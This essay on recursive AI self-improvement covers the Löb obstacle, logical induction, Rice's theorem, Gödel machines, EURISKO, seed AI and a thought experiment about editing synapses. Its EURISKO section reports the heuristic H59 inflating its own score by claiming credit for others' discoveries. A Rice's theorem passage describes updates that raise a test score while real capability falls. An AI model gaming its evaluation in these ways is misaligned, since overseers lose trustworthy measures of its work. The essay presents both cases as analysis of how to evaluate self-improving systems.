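Giving the agent an axiom that its own formal system is trustworthy would make the system inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, so the agent could prove that any action is good. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the harm informally with what they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a sound argument that a later self will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

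An agent that can't fully trust its successors avoids this trap. It has no proof that waiting will work, so it presses the button. A good theory of self-trust therefore has to allow the harmless rewrites that the obstacle blocks, without allowing the endless delay in the paradox.

The paradox depends on an infinite future. If the button must be pressed within 100 steps, the agent at step 100 has no successor to rely on and presses it. A utility function that values later rewards less also gives the agent a reason to act now. The paradox is therefore less of a problem for real machines, which all have finite lives, than for theories meant to hold without a time limit.

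### Trust without certainty

People often trust their future judgement without being able to prove it sound. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a mathematical version of this trust. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises the probabilities as it computes longer.

Even if a logical inductor currently gives a statement a low probability, it gives the statement, roughly speaking, at least a 95% probability on the assumption that it will later put that probability above 95%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that logical inductors don't expect their future probabilities to be too high or too low on average.

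Complete self-trust would still lead to contradictions. One example is the statement "my future self will give this statement a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the statement is false, so an inductor that knows this should give it a very low probability and disagree with its future self. The theorem in *Logical Induction* allows for this by using slightly imprecise information about the future probability. If the inductor knows only that this probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell whether it will be above or below, so it gives the statement a probability of about 0.5 and agrees with its future self.

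This is a substantial improvement on the limit set by Löb's theorem, under which a formal system can prove that a proof of a statement would guarantee its truth only if it can already prove the statement. But the result applies to the same procedure after more computing, and its guarantees hold in the long run, not for each judgement. They don't show that a redesigned successor would reason or act well.

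Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system that used probabilities instead of proofs also ran into the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form. Löb's theorem also causes problems outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences about their own beliefs. It offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

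In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to tiling with agents that maximise expected utility and don't need proofs. A property of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it. They studied updateless decision theory, which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. They proved that an agent using one version of the theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it computes its choices.

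They find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision. In a second version the agent decides case by case, but the proof also has to assume that its separate decisions fit together, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Both results are also about stability. In this model, an agent modifies itself by fixing particular choices in advance, so the theorems can't show when it should trust a successor that thinks better than it does.

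### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can judge the behaviour of every program. Yampolskiy lists it among the obstacles to evaluation, and it seems to pose a problem for any system that has to recognise improvements.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. It proves that no gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. As in the proof against a general predictor, the candidate runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

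The usual reply is that a self-improving system can choose which programs to consider and reject any it can't decide about, so it doesn't have to judge every program. A programmer can replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one and prove that the two always return the same list, even though no procedure could decide this for every pair of routines. Schmidhuber also notes that Rice's theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

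Moser and colleagues show that, if the proof system is sound, a machine that accepts only updates proven to help never accepts a bad one, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. It may still accept infinitely many others, and recursive self-improvement doesn't require finding every improvement as long as the machine finds enough.

A gate can avoid the theorem by testing candidates for a fixed time. The self-defeating candidate then fails, because it has to run the whole gate and can't finish within the limit. But the gate then measures performance within the time limit, which may differ from the performance its designers care about.

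Suppose a program can solve ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on all of them. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, its test score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. Every update met the gate's standard because it raised the score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

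### Finding proofs and defining "better"

Proof search was long the Gödel machine's obvious practical weakness. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving less time to longer ones. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the search time. Even if that program needed only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher would take around 10<sup>23</sup> steps to finish it. At a billion steps per second, that is about three million years. The machine might speed up its searcher before then, but it would first have to prove that it should make the change.

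Language models don't have to search this way. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, points out that they can now propose changes to a system together with proofs that the changes meet the system's requirements. The system can use the models without trusting them, because a small, reliable program can check their proofs.

Amin built a working system on this principle, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while running. A person, a language model or a search procedure may propose a change, but the system accepts it only with a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified. One accepted change gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that "(2 3 4)" now multiplies the numbers and returns 24. The system rejected another change that would have doubled every numerical result.

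The proofs in Amin's example show that a change preserves the interpreter's existing behavior, but they don't show that the change is an improvement. A change that doubles every result is rejected because "(+ 1 2)" would no longer return 3. The accepted change is harmless, but the person who wanted it must judge whether it is useful. Preserving existing behavior is a much easier requirement to write down than Schmidhuber's target theorem, which needs axioms about the environment and everything that counts as a reward.

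Better proof search helps a great deal with software improvements that are easy to define exactly, such as returning the same answers in fewer steps. It helps very little with improving a program that gives medical advice. Whether a new version will give better advice depends on patients, diseases and what people value, so nobody can write down axioms that would let the machine prove it will.

A Gödel machine could therefore improve its well-defined parts, such as its sorting routines and its proof searcher's subroutines, long before it could prove anything about its overall intelligence. Zhang and colleagues report that most builders of self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical tests, which require a way to score the results but no axioms about the world.

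## EURISKO and the plan for an AI that understands itself

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s, could change its own rules for making discoveries, including the rules it used for changing rules. It made a change first and then tested it, whereas a Gödel machine proves that a change will help before making it.

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, for which Lenat received his doctorate in 1976. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but isn't guaranteed to work. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight". One of AM's heuristics was to look for extreme examples of a concept. By applying it to divisors,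 AM found the numbers that have only two, which are the primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics for sets worked poorly in number theory, and the share rose slightly when he added new heuristics by hand. He then set out to build a program that could find new heuristics on its own.

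### Heuristics that change heuristics

EURISKO stores everything as "units", which are lists of named slots (Lenat, 1983). The unit for a weapon in a war game has slots for its accuracy and the damage it does. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for when it applies, the actions to take, its creator and its "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. Because heuristics and weapons have the same format, a heuristic that modifies units can work on either.

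In one of Lenat's examples, EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic was to generalise anything that had often been useful, so EURISKO tried to generalise H12. H12 had a quick preliminary test with several conditions joined by AND. EURISKO changed the AND to OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough. The new version passed the preliminary test much more often but was relevant no more often than before.

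EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising that kind of preliminary test. Most were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

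EURISKO had become slightly better at improving heuristics. To do so, it needed information about which slot held the test and how the altered version performed, but not a full explanation of H12.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. Each ship has about 50 adjustable features, so nobody could test every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, much like the fleets most players used. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between different versions and looked for rules that distinguished winning fleets from losing ones. This took about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing.

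The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost more ships than its opponent in every exchange of fire, but it started with many more. A battle that began with 96 ships against 20 went to 81 against 15, then 70 against 11, and later 46 against 1. The fleet also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. EURISKO had adopted this idea after a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat.

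Lenat won the 1981 national tournament with this fleet, though he had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new fleet. They then told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped competing.

The second win is evidence that EURISKO had become better at designing fleets. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, which would have been too little time for the program a year earlier. Some of what it had learned still applied, including a heuristic that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

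Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This would be useless in a real navy, but the designs were evaluated under the Traveller rules.

### The heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

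One of EURISKO's first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached a Worth score of 999. Lenat investigated and found that it did nothing useful. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score.

This was hard to prevent because heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code where the heuristics couldn't modify it. A heuristic's score depended on records that other heuristics could edit, whereas a bad fleet lost its simulated battles regardless of who was credited with designing it.

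Lenat also did part of the evaluation himself. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the tournament win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs.

For decades, outsiders couldn't check this because Lenat hadn't released the source code, and some doubted that the program had worked as he described. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposed testing whether ordinary methods could achieve the same result. If they could, the wins would be weak evidence for the value of heuristics that rewrite heuristics.

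In 2023 a programmer found EURISKO's code in a public archive of old Stanford files, where Lenat's directories had been password-protected until his death. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". So the program was real, but that doesn't show how well it would have done without Lenat's daily corrections.

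### Lenat's explanation of the stall

Lenat at first thought that AM had stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics. He later put more weight on how the programs represented their ideas. His paper with Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also emphasises this point.

AM defined each concept with a short program in Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that such simple edits often produced something meaningful. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kind of edit mostly produced junk.

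Heuristics had this problem from the start, because the code for one could be more than a page long. Lenat divided the code among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and simple edits began to work again. EURISKO could also create slots itself. When the list of parts in each of its computer chip designs became too long, it replaced the list with separate slots for gates, wires and so on.

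AM's decline resembles the moving-target objection, since the program's creations outgrew its ability to improve them. But the remedy was to reorganise the material into smaller pieces, not to find a more powerful mind. Premise 3, that each improvement makes a mind more complex, doesn't account for this kind of improvement.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Critics of self-improvement often cite AM and EURISKO as examples of the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall finds this ironic because the two programs came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

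Hall examines three arguments for calling unlimited self-improvement a fallacy. One, from animals, is that every known animal has a ceiling on what it can learn. Humans seem to have one too, since children learn in fixed phases and adults don't become more intelligent at an ever-increasing rate. Another, from experience, is that decades of attempts had failed. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the more general ones "learned" only when people programmed them.

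The argument from inductive bias is more theoretical. Every learner has to favour some patterns over others. A program that assumes all relationships are straight lines can learn one from two points, but it will never learn a curve. A program that allows any curve can fit the same two points in endless ways, so it needs far more data. Learning therefore gets slower as the learner gets more general, which seems to rule out a learner that is both general and useful.

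Hall replies that the failures all come from brains and programs less capable than unlimited self-improvement would require. No factory has ever built a complete copy of itself, but living cells do so all the time, so a record of engineering failures doesn't prove that something is impossible. He also points to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that can find any regularity in a sequence of data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no limit to how closely programs can approximate it. On inductive bias, he replies that a community of researchers with different biases can eventually find one that suits the problem.

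These replies are good reasons to reject the claim that self-improvement must stall, but they are weaker evidence that it can continue forever. Hall argues, for example, that Neanderthal technology barely changed for 100,000 years while modern humans spread across the planet, and infers that humans have a general, unlimited ability to learn. But the comparison shows only that humans passed a threshold that Neanderthals didn't, and their ability to learn may still have a limit. Solomonoff induction likewise provides no estimate of how much computing each better approximation would take.

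### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. In Yampolskiy's example, such a compiler processes its own code, and the gains shrink from 20% to 3% and soon disappear.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, explains why an ordinary optimising compiler gains speed only once from compiling itself. The faster version produces exactly the same output, so a second round returns the same program. Further gains are possible if the compiler normally runs out of time before trying every optimisation, because a faster version can try more of them.

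Suppose that the original compiler finds a 20% speedup and that the speedup is proportional to the amount of searching. The new version searches 20% more, so it finds a speedup of 24% over the original. The next finds 24.8%. If *s* is the total speedup after a round and *k* is the speedup the original compiler finds, then

next *s* = *k*(1 + *s*)

When *k* is 0.2, *s* approaches a limit of *k*/(1 − *k*), or 25%. After the second round, the compiler is only about 3% faster than after the first (1.24/1.20), which agrees with Yampolskiy's figures. If *k* were 0.5, the compiler would end up twice as fast as it was originally, and if *k* were 1 or more, its speed would grow without limit.

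The compiler stalls because it never has any understanding of its purpose and its methods stay the same however fast it runs, not because it has become harder to understand. Yudkowsky made a similar point about programs with a limited set of heuristics in *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, a 1999 mailing-list message. He wrote that such programs may come to improve faster, but "they can't improve in qualitatively new ways".

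### An AI designed to understand itself

Yudkowsky's alternative was a self-understanding system he called seed AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he accepts part of the moving-target objection, agreeing that the less intelligent an AI is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. But he thinks a weak AI would have the same trouble understanding any complicated system, not just itself.

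A young seed AI should therefore start with small parts of itself for which the programmers have supplied clear measures of success. It might work on its memory, for example, and measure how quickly it retrieves a concept. As it becomes more capable, it can take on larger parts.

Measuring one part at a time can mislead, however. A change that makes memory faster might also make it return less useful concepts, so that the whole system gets worse while the measured part improves. This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan because he describes intelligence as the product of many parts that depend on one another. The AI eventually has to understand how each part contributes to the whole, and he divides its progress towards this into four "epochs":

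1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the underlying method, as an optimising compiler does.
2. It can change the method to suit a simple idea of what the code is for. A stack, for example, is a store that returns the most recent item first, and the AI would know that two differently built stacks do the same job.
3. It can connect simple measures of usefulness, such as the speed and relevance of its memory, to particular algorithms. It can then invent and test new ones.
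4. It can connect a theory of intelligence to its own thinking and to its source code, and can invent new processes that make the whole system more intelligent.

In 2002 Yudkowsky considered even the second epoch out of reach for existing AI. Language models that write code have since reached it. Reaching an epoch doesn't guarantee improvement, because the algorithms an AI invents may all be worse than those its programmers wrote. He therefore uses a separate set of epochs to describe how much of the progress comes from the programmers and how much from the AI. In the early ones the programmers make nearly all the progress, and in the last one he describes, the AI makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but less well.

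### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same while its products accumulate and build on one another. His main example is human culture, since knowledge has grown enormously while the brains that produce it have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the products make the improver more intelligent.

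The researcher Eric Baum saw no real difference between the two. He argued that cultural inventions such as the axiomatic method improve thinking itself, so the improver changes too. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006) that such inventions are instructions for using a brain that people didn't build and can't redesign, and that teaching them to a chimpanzee achieves very little.

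Baum is right that the boundary isn't sharp, because a person who learns algebra can solve problems and make discoveries they couldn't before. Yudkowsky's distinction is more useful as a matter of degree, depending on how much of itself an improver can change with what it produces. By this standard EURISKO was quite far towards the strong end. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky calls it more recursive, in an important sense, than either humans or natural selection. EURISKO still stalled, so being able to modify oneself deeply isn't enough to keep improving.

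Yudkowsky's plan accounts for this by requiring the programmers to first create a system with some general intelligence. He writes that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", and that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of building a seed AI, not an easy way to build one. He adds that general intelligence might not be strictly necessary, since evolution produced human minds without it, but evolution took a very long time.

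This concession makes the plan more plausible but a weaker answer to the objection. The plan explains how an AI that already understands a good deal could apply that understanding to itself, but people would still have to do the hardest part, which is creating that understanding.

### What EURISKO lacked

A lack of self-understanding did limit EURISKO in one respect. Lenat had stored its main control procedure as units so that the program could rewrite it, but the rewrites always caused bugs. He blamed "an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". EURISKO could successfully modify only code stored in units, where each slot came with information about the code's usual format, purpose and running time. Only about half of its own functions had units.

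This supports a modest version of premise 1, since edits worked where the program had some information about what the code was for and failed where it didn't. But the same was true of Lisp code unrelated to EURISKO's own workings, so its trouble with its own code was part of a general weakness at programming.

More computing power would have helped for a while. When AM's success rate fell from 62.5% to 10%, it needed an average of 10 attempts per good concept instead of 1.6, which a computer about six times as fast could make up for. But if each extra line in a definition halved the chance that a random edit would work, twenty more lines would make success about a million times less likely, and faster computers would soon not be enough.

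A better evaluator would have stopped H59 and reduced the need for Lenat's corrections. But EURISKO had a good evaluator in Traveller, where simulated battles showed which fleet was better, and it still ran out of things to try in one run.

The most likely main cause is therefore that EURISKO lacked knowledge that would have helped it think of promising changes. Lenat seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he moved on to Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts about the world, because he had decided AI needed a large base of knowledge. Yudkowsky blames a lack of "insight", meaning abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. The two men disagree about whether people can supply the missing knowledge by typing in facts, but neither explanation depends on the program having become too complex to understand itself.

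The evidence for any of these explanations is limited. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and then stalled. Now that EURISKO runs again, researchers could test some of the explanations, for example by giving it far more computing time or by running it without a person to delete its bad heuristics.

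## A person who could edit every synapse in their own brain

EURISKO could rewrite much of its own code but stopped producing good ideas about what to write. A thought experiment often raised alongside the moving-target objection puts a person in a similar position.

Suppose a device lets a woman strengthen, weaken, add or remove any synapse in her own brain. It works painlessly and exactly, but it gives her no new knowledge, so she understands her brain no better than she did before. The usual view is that she couldn't make herself more intelligent, because she would still lack:

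- a map of her neurons and the synapses between them;
- a reading of what each connection does, since a map wouldn't show whether a synapse helps her recognise faces, keep her balance or both;
- a design for something better, since knowing what every synapse does now wouldn't reveal which arrangement would work better;
- a safe test, since she has only one brain and needs it to judge the results.

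Looking inward doesn't help her much. Yudkowsky observes that people can remember a birthday party but can't remember the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, storing it. He writes that "we can think thoughts about thoughts, but not thoughts about individual neurons".

Trial and error would be far too slow if she edited one synapse at a time. Suppose her score on a memory test varies by about 5 points from day to day, and strengthening a certain synapse would raise her average by 0.01 points. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so she would need at least (5/0.01)<sup>2</sup>, or 250,000, tests to notice the gain. At one test a day, that would take almost 700 years, and a typical synapse would probably affect her score far less than this. She could notice the effects of bigger edits sooner, but a big random edit is much more likely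 to do harm.

### Three million years of decisions

*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a standard neuroscience textbook's figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in the human brain. If the woman made one decision a second and never slept, she would need about 3.2 million years to consider each synapse once. Other estimates of the number of synapses per neuron are higher. With 86 billion neurons, the highest of them would give her about 41 million years of work.

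She couldn't memorise the map either. To record where a synapse leads, she has to name one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes 37 binary digits, or bits (2<sup>37</sup> is about 137 billion). The exact number of neurons makes little difference, since the lowest and highest totals that Nowinski considers, 30 billion and 138 billion, would take 35 and 38 bits. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) questioned whether anyone really knows the number, and Lent (2025) defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.

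A synapse's strength seems to hold far less than that. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the amount using a tiny block of rat hippocampus. They looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so they ought to be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Size is a good guide to strength. Sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8%, while sizes across the sample varied 60-fold. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

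Later estimates are similar or lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block of tissue by a different method and found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes and a storage capacity of 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals.

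If human synapses hold 4.7 bits each, the strengths of all 10<sup>14</sup> can store about 59 terabytes. A literal list of where each synapse leads would take about 460 terabytes, nearly eight times as much, so she couldn't store it in her synapses even if she forgot everything else.

### Compression, notes and computers

The list is already fairly compact. *Cellular computation and cognition* considers a grid with a row and a column for each of the 10<sup>10</sup> neurons in the human cortex. The grid would take 10<sup>20</sup> bits, almost all of them zeros, because most pairs of neurons have no connection.

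She can shorten the list further by ignoring the order of each neuron's targets. If a neuron has 1,000 targets among *N* possible ones, the number of bits per synapse is

log<sub>2</sub> C(*N*, 1000) / 1000

where C(*N*, 1000) is the number of ways to choose 1,000 targets. With 86 billion neurons to choose from, this comes to about 28 bits instead of 37. The real choice is narrower, because development rules out many connections between distant parts of the brain. If each neuron had only 10,000 possible targets, the formula would give 4.7 bits. But even then the wiring list would fill all the space that her synapses' strengths provide.

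A synapse stores information in which neuron it connects to as well as in its strength, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the two separately. A brain that could store memories in its wiring would have room for more than 59 terabytes. But the woman would have to rewire her brain to store the list this way, which would make the list out of date.

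Notes and computers solve the storage problem. The 460-terabyte list would fit on 23 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Nowinski's fuller format, which also identifies the contact points on both neurons, takes between 0.6 and 18 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) for 86 billion neurons. He calculates that the supercomputer Frontier could handle the human brain's synapses if there are between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron.

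Computers also shorten the 3 million years, because they let her decide about synapses in groups. Suppose she sorts her neurons into 1,000 types and chooses one rule for each pair of types, such as "strengthen every synapse from this type to that one by 5%". There are a million such pairs, so at one decision a second she would finish in under 12 days. The large numbers are therefore a good argument against editing a brain from memory and by hand, but engineers don't work that way on anything complicated. She would have more trouble finding rules worth applying than getting through all the decisions.

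### The argument from human inability

Some people conclude from the thought experiment that an AI with human-level intelligence couldn't upgrade itself. They argue that humans have general intelligence, yet couldn't upgrade their own brains even with perfect tools.

Yampolskiy makes a version of this argument about DNA, which he treats as people's source code and which they have failed to understand. He concludes that human-level ability may not be enough for recursive self-improvement, and that nobody knows how far above human level an AI would have to be to overcome the "complexity barrier" to understanding itself.

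Another version compares the brain to a car. An expert mechanic may understand exactly how a car works and still be unable to design a fundamentally better one. Likewise, neuroscientists might fully explain the brain and still have no idea how to build a better one.

Explaining how something works and designing a better version are different skills. But a mechanic who can't design a new car can still tune the engine or fit better tyres, and self-improvement can begin with similar changes. Cars have also improved greatly over the past century, though probably no one understands every part of a modern one. Engineers work on separate parts, build prototypes and test them.

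The DNA comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers can do more with source code than read it. They can change a line, run the program and see what happened within seconds. Someone who changed a gene for intelligence in an embryo would have to wait about twenty years to see the full effect. Yampolskiy himself lists editability and instant copying as advantages that AI systems have over people.

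Whether people can redesign brains also has little bearing on whether an AI can redesign an AI. A better guide is whether people can redesign AI systems, which they do all the time. An AI that was as good as human researchers at every part of that work could improve systems like itself, even if it was no better than they are at redesigning brains. This doesn't prove that the improvements would compound, but it removes the argument's reason for expecting that a human-level AI couldn't make any.

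People already improve their brains by changing synapses when they learn. A woman who practises the piano for a year changes her synapses and plays better, without knowing which ones changed. Practice also makes her better at improving, since an experienced pianist can learn a new piece much faster than a beginner.

This kind of self-improvement has narrow limits. A concert pianist of forty presumably doesn't learn pieces hundreds of times faster than she did as a prodigy of twelve, and getting better at the piano doesn't improve the way her synapses learn. But ordinary learning shows that useful edits exist, and that a brain can find many of them without a map or a theory. Premise 1 of the moving-target objection is therefore false for ordinary learning, though it could still be true of changes that learning can't achieve.

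### Why brains resist upgrading

Yudkowsky, who proposed seed AI, has argued that such changes would be very hard to make in a human brain. Every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so an apparent upgrade to one part may cause trouble in another.

For example, enlarging the frontal cortex might not make people smarter, even though it grew a great deal during human evolution. Yudkowsky cites Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7, as a warning. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable and often speak early and fluently, but as children they lack the normal fear of strangers, and some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of these traits to the brain's proportions. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal areas are spared, so signals from the frontal areas have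 too much influence.

This explanation is uncertain, since children who find most other things difficult may simply get more practice at talking. But it illustrates a danger for the woman with the device. If she strengthens one part of her brain, she also changes its influence on every part it connects to.

The danger grows with the number of changes. Even if each one had a 90% chance of doing no harm, she would have only a 12% chance of getting through 20 of them unharmed. If she could recognise and undo each failure, 20 successful changes would take about 22 attempts. Her safety therefore depends largely on noticing failures, but Yudkowsky points out that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear, and that her goals might drift too gradually for her to notice.

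Brains can also compensate for some injuries, with other areas taking over the work of the damaged ones. This should make small editing mistakes less disastrous, but it may make improvements harder too, because the brain might also compensate for a deliberate change and cancel its effect.

### The Algernon principle

As a teenager, Yudkowsky also gave a more general reason for pessimism, which he called Algernon's Law. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation temporarily turns a man with an intellectual disability into a genius. *What is Algernon's Law?* summarises the idea as a claim that any enhancement of a biological ability must make some other ability worse, since evolution would otherwise have already adopted the enhancement.

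The principle is false when stated this strongly. *Subject X17′s Surgery*, a forum post about one of Yudkowsky's short stories, lists several ways a simple operation could increase intelligence even though no mutation ever had. The operation might use a material the body can't make, or depend on the particular shape of the patient's adult brain. It might also have a side effect that would have been fatal in prehistoric times but hardly matters now. The post suggests that such an operation almost certainly exists, though inventing it might take superhuman intelligence.

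A change that is easy to make physically may be impossible to make genetically, especially a change to individual synapses. If human genes hold roughly 10<sup>7</sup> bits of information, as Mahoney estimated, there is one bit for every ten million synapses. Genes can influence how synapses form and how they change during learning, but they can't specify each one. Natural selection has therefore never acted on most of the edits that the device makes possible, so their absence from human brains is no evidence that they are bad.

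The principle is more plausible for broad changes, such as making every synapse in the cortex a little stronger or raising the level of a chemical that helps form memories. Mutations could easily cause such changes, and if more of the chemical had no drawbacks, people would probably already produce more of it.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe turned this reasoning into a test for proposed enhancements. Anyone who proposes one should be able to answer "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" The paper describes three kinds of good answer.

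Some changes to the brain that evolution didn't make may be improvements now because circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. For most of human history food was often scarce, so a brain that used more energy could easily have done more harm than good. Today many people would be glad to burn more calories in exchange for more mental energy. The birth canal also used to limit the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. In humans, brain size correlates at about 0.4 with cognitive ability, so it accounts for roughly 16% of the variation between people. A slightly longer period of brain growth in the womb or in infancy might therefore be a real improvement today, even if it would have been harmful in the past.

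The demands on the brain have also changed. A hunter-gatherer had to keep watching for predators and enemies, while an office worker may need to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that more capacity for abstract symbols could be worthwhile even if it left less of the cortex for smell or navigating by landmarks.

Evolution may also have been unable to produce some useful traits. It couldn't have made silicon chips, even if they would have helped the brain. It can also get stuck, because each step has to be an advantage in itself. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't gradually eliminate it. Evolution is also slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or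 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

The remaining explanation for why evolution hasn't already made an improvement is that it favours whatever leaves the most descendants, whereas people also value happiness, music and mathematics. Many people consider contraception an improvement, but evolution didn't provide it because it reduces the number of descendants. Bostrom and colleagues compare this case to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rain.

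These answers require a kind of understanding that the moving-target objection leaves out. Someone can know why evolution kept a brain small without knowing how the brain works, and can use this knowledge to judge which changes are promising. But the test doesn't guarantee that a change is safe. Some drugs let people sleep less, but sleep has functions that scientists don't fully understand, so Bostrom and colleagues advise more caution about these drugs than about a change that only burns calories.

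The test is of limited use to the woman with the device. It might lead her to look for ways to trade peripheral awareness for better concentration, but she still wouldn't know which synapses to change. Some of the most promising ideas, such as growing a larger brain, aren't changes to existing synapses.

### Changing everything in proportion

The economist Robin Hanson suggested getting around the problem of interdependent parts by scaling them all together. If every part of the brain ran twice as fast, each would still receive its signals at the right time relative to the others. One could also add neurons everywhere in the same proportion, then experiment with the relative sizes of different areas. Biology limited which brain speeds and sizes could evolve, so there is no evolutionary reason to expect these changes to fail.

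Proportional scaling requires very little understanding of how a brain works, but it can cause problems because the outside world wouldn't speed up along with the brain. If a brain learns to link events that occur within a second of each other, then after a tenfold speedup, events one second apart would seem ten seconds apart, and the brain might fail to link them.

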